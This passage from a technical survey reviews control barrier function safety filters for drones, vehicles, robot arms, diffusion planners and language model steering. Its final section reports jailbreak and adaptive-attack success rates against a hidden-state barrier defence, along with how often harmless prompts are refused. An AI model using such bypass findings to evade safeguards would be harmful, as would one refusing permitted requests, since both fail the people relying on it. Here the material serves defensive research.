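In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun and colleagues use a neural network to supply the recovery manoeuvre of a backup CBF. The certified set contains only states from which the simulated manoeuvre succeeds, so the network's errors cannot invalidate the safety proof, and the network itself does not need to be verified. Only the small set around an equilibrium where the manoeuvre ends needs its own proof, which uses a Lyapunov function to show that a linear controller can keep the system there.

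A badly trained recovery network shrinks the certified set, but the filter still does not count a state as safe if the simulated recovery from it fails.

To decide which actions are acceptable, the filter computes how a small change in the current state would shift the simulated path, which gives constraints that are linear in the action. For the drone under a ceiling, which has ten state variables and four inputs, the quadratic program has 110 constraints: 101 on the height along the simulated path, one on the end of the path, and eight input limits. Adding two side walls raises the total to 312 constraints and the time per decision from 0.62 to 0.82 ms. The drone stayed below the ceiling and between the walls in all 10,000 test episodes.

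The learned manoeuvre recovered from 84% of the relevant test states, compared with 60% for a formula-based manoeuvre. Near the ceiling, the rates were 69.3% and 35.5%.

The lane-keeping vehicle has three state variables, so the group could map the certified set on a grid of 201 × 121 × 201 points, or nearly 4.9 million states. Their measure of the set's size rose from 0.23 with the formula to 0.33 with the learned manoeuvre, and the vehicle's typical sideways error fell from 0.97 to 0.53 m. In a separate test with a longer simulation time, the learned set covered 98.18% of the largest possible safe set on the cross-section they examined. Such a grid is impractical for the ten-variable drone, whose filter checks only the states the drone visits.

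The theorem assumes an exact, deterministic model, a starting state inside the certified set, and fast enough decisions. The filter also checks only a finite number of points along each simulated path, so the proof needs bounds on what can happen between them. Yun and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, with known dynamics, so the perfect safety record supports the theory and the implementation but is weak evidence that the method would keep a real drone safe in wind.

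### When the model of the machine is learned

If f and g come from data, the filter needs a margin ρ for the error in its predictions, as it does for an outside disturbance:

predicted ḣ ≥ −α(h) + ρ.

This works as long as the error in the predicted ḣ never exceeds ρ. But a learned model's error depends on the action, so it can grow when a new policy acts differently from the one that produced the data.

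Kushwaha and Biron measured this effect with their Koopman filter. They set ρ to cover 95% of the prediction errors in data from a collection policy. On new episodes from the same policy, it covered 94% to 96%. On policies trained with reinforcement learning, coverage fell as low as 3% for the quadrotors and 0.2% for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Coverage tended to be lower the further a policy's actions were from those of the collection policy.

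This happened because the collection policy's actions depended almost entirely on the state. Suppose a system follows x⁺ = x + 0.1u, where x⁺ is the next state, and the collection policy always sets u = −2x. Every next state in the data is then 0.8x. The model x⁺ = 0.6x − 0.1u fits these data perfectly, so a margin calibrated on them would be zero, but the model has the wrong sign for the effect of u. If a new policy sets u = 1 at x = 1, the system moves to 1.1 but the model predicts 0.5.

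Adding random noise to the actions separates the effect of the action from the effect of the state. In the original quadrotor data, noise accounted for only about 3% of the variation in the actions. The model's estimates of how the four motors affect vertical speed were off by +37%, +352%, +92% and −238%, so the last estimate had the wrong sign.

Kushwaha and Biron then increased the noise from a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.3, in normalised units, and the errors shrank to between −25% and +12%. After they collected new data this way for all the quadrotor tasks, median coverage on the trained policies was between 0.88 and 0.96. They also tried keeping the poor model and recalibrating the margin on the new policy's data. This restored coverage, but the margins became 5 to 13 times larger and used up much of the correction the motors could deliver.

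Even with more noise, median coverage was only 0.64 on the walking robot, Walker, and 0.53 on the running robot, HalfCheetah, probably because the model's features represent foot contact poorly. During training on these two tasks, the filter therefore increases its margin by a large amount after each error beyond the margin and decreases it by a small amount after each error within it. With this adjustment, Walker exceeded its speed limit in 2.4% of steps, compared with 31.9% with a fixed margin, and HalfCheetah in 0.0%, compared with 72.3%.

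Even at these low rates, 80% of Walker's test episodes and 28% of HalfCheetah's contained at least one violation with the final margin. A margin that covers 95% of steps still leaves about 50 uncovered steps in an episode of 1,000, and those steps matter most for robots that spend nearly all their time close to the limit.

### Barrier filters on vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model is a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a CBF filter called AEGIS to one such model, π₀.₅, without retraining it. A separate vision-language model identifies the object the arm is most likely to hit. A detector finds that object in the image, and depth cameras supply points on its surface. The filter then fits an ellipsoid around the points and another around the robot's gripper.

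The state consists of the gripper's position, its orientation, and a variable that selects a plane touching the gripper's ellipsoid. The function h is the distance from this plane to the obstacle's ellipsoid, so the plane separates the two bodies when h is positive. The motion model is ṗ = 0.2u, where p is the gripper's position and u is the commanded movement, with a similar equation for rotation.

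They tested AEGIS in 1,600 simulated episodes. It raised the share of collision-free episodes from 18.7% to 77.9% when the robot could move its gripper but not rotate it, and from 17.1% to 68.9% when it could do both. Task success also rose, from 50.9% to 68.1% without rotation and from 57.8% to 67.5% with it, partly because the unfiltered arm often knocked over objects that then got in its way.

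Their theorem assumes that the two ellipsoids completely enclose the obstacle and the gripper. The modelled gripper stops as soon as the command is zero, so it is passively safe in Kim's sense, and an acceptable action is easy to find in the model. It is harder to ensure that perception is accurate and that the real arm moves as the model predicts. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to perception errors and to parts of the arm that the filter did not cover.

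Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, addresses both problems. The filter guards the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids, and it tracks the obstacle's position in the camera image every five control steps. Across six simulated conditions, the filter reduced collisions from 65.62% to 27.27% of episodes, compared with 35.74% for AEGIS. Task success hardly changed, going from 62.93% to 61.38%. On a physical arm, contact occurred in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

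Better perception alone would not have eliminated the remaining collisions. In the condition where the obstacle moved furthest, the collision rate was 22.44% with the camera system and still 18.43% when the filter received the obstacle's exact shape and motion. Some of these collisions may be minor, since the test counts any disturbance of the obstacle above 1 mm, even if the robot did not touch it.

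Agarwal states that the theorem does not cover the deployed system. The theorem assumes that the obstacle is fixed, the geometry is exact, control is continuous and an acceptable action is always available. In practice, the obstacle moves between updates, and the model only approximates how the arm's links move. If the quadratic program has no solution, the robot carries out the unfiltered action. Agarwal therefore treats the reduction in collisions as an experimental result. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) proposes a related filter that uses the vision-language-action model's own attention as a guide.

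### Plans from diffusion models

A diffusion planner starts with a random trajectory and refines all of it over many denoising steps. Flow-matching planners work similarly. Several methods apply a barrier condition during this refinement. The state is then a point on the unfinished plan, h measures its distance from danger, and time counts refinement steps. The correction can move each point directly, so the model is essentially ẋ = u. If every optimization problem has a solution, the theorem can ensure that the finished plan lies in the safe set, but a machine may still be unable to follow that plan.

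Jang, Ancha and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Sampling Dynamics with Execution Dynamics*, tested three such planners on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with a limit on the height of its torso. The plans from all three satisfied the barrier, but when the robot carried them out, the violation rates were 85% for SafeDiffuser, 60% for SafeFM and 99% for SafeFlowMatcher. On a simulated racing track, some of the corrected plans did not follow the track, because their points were scattered.

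Their own planner generates one step at a time, in the robot's physical time. A simple controller turns that step into a command, and a high-order CBF filters the command before execution. The state is now the robot's position and velocity, and the filter uses a model of the robot's motion. On Hopper, the filtered planner had a violation rate of 0% and a task score of 51.4, compared with 57.4 without the filter. Each decision took 7.3 ms, while SafeDiffuser took about a second.

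This is much closer to the theorem, but Jang and colleagues do not prove that the filter always has a solution. In their largest maze, the filter sometimes had no solution, and a few runs violated the barrier. On one racing track, every plan satisfied the barrier, but the violation rate in execution was still 20%, down from 97% without the filter. All their tests were in simulation.

*Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control* (2025) accounts for the machine's motion differently, by placing a discrete barrier condition between consecutive states of the plan. It assumes that a model can find an action for each transition and that the actions have no limits. A plan for the vehicle in front of the wall could therefore require more braking than the vehicle can deliver.

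*Model-Based Diffusion Optimal Control for Multi-Robot Motion Planning* (2026) instead corrects the proposed actions while simulating their effects. It uses linear approximations of the dynamics and the barrier around each proposal, so larger corrections bring larger errors. *PC-Diffuser* (2026) filters a driving planner using a standard vehicle model whose state consists of two position coordinates, heading, steering angle and speed. This gives h and the dynamics their usual physical meaning, though the model leaves out tyre slip.

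In *D-SafeMPC*, Sayar, Daş and colleagues (2026) use barrier and Lyapunov functions to guide the denoising, and they refine the trajectory at every step with model predictive control, which optimises a short sequence of future actions. They report better safety and task success than earlier methods in four simulated robot-arm settings, and they also tested the method on a physical arm.

### Steering the output of language models

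A language model has no position or speed to put into h, so *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that one of its layers computes for each token (a word or part of a word). The function h is a five-layer neural network trained to distinguish the hidden states of safe responses from those of unsafe ones. The method treats the change in the hidden state from one token to the next as the proposed action, and the filter corrects this change when the condition fails.

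Training penalizes errors on safe and unsafe states but not violations of the derivative condition. Penalizing those violations would add little under the assumed dynamics, ẋ = u with no limits on u, because some input satisfies the condition wherever the gradient of h is not zero. The model is passively safe, like the robot that controls its velocity directly. The labels are also coarse, because every token in an unsafe response counts as unsafe, even those in a harmless opening.

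With 14 separately trained barriers, one for each category of risk, the share of harmful responses from the small model Qwen2-1.5B fell from 22.77% to 0.86%. The filter combines the barriers into one function that is never higher than the lowest of them, so keeping it nonnegative keeps all 14 nonnegative. With linear barriers instead of neural ones, the rate was 2.89%.

A second experiment on the same model used prompts designed to bypass its safety training. Adaptive attacks are prompts optimised against the defended model. The table also gives the share of harmless prompts the model refused and its accuracy on tests of general knowledge (MMLU) and mathematics (GSM8K).

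| α | Ordinary attacks that succeed (%) | Adaptive attacks that succeed (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 23.89 | 62.00 | 27.60 | 55.69 | 24.94 |
| 0.001 | 0.20 | 56.80 | 28.00 | 55.72 | 13.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.66 | 24.80 | 29.44 | 55.65 | 12.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 12.67 | 60.13 | 50.24 | 12.36 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 2.67 | 76.93 | 37.80 | 7.25 |

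A larger α makes this filter stricter because the filter mainly acts outside the safe set, where a larger α requires a faster return. Tran and colleagues use α = 0.01 and say that the filter preserves the model's usefulness. This holds for three of the four models they tested, whose mathematics scores changed by less than two percentage points, but Qwen2-1.5B lost about half its score even at the weakest setting.

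The safety theorem contributes little beyond the form of the correction. It assumes that the hidden state moves exactly where the filter sends it, but the next hidden state also depends on the rest of the network and on which token the model picks. With α = 0.01, the condition requires a negative h to rise by only 1% of its remaining shortfall per token, so 37% of the original shortfall may remain after 100 tokens. Tran and colleagues state that their guarantee depends on an accurate learned barrier and applies to hidden states, with no worst-case guarantee for the text. The experiments are good evidence that the steering reduces harmful output, but adaptive attacks still succeed 24.8% of the time, which is far from forward invariance.

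Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, use a more detailed model, in which the state moves through the internal representation of a transformer (the usual architecture of language models) in continuous time. A toxicity classifier defines the boundary of the safe set. They object that an ordinary CBF lets the state come arbitrarily close to this boundary, and use a barrier Lyapunov function to keep a fixed distance from it. They prove that the state keeps this distance if it starts far enough away and the input can move the representation in the required directions. Their simulations used a small transformer.
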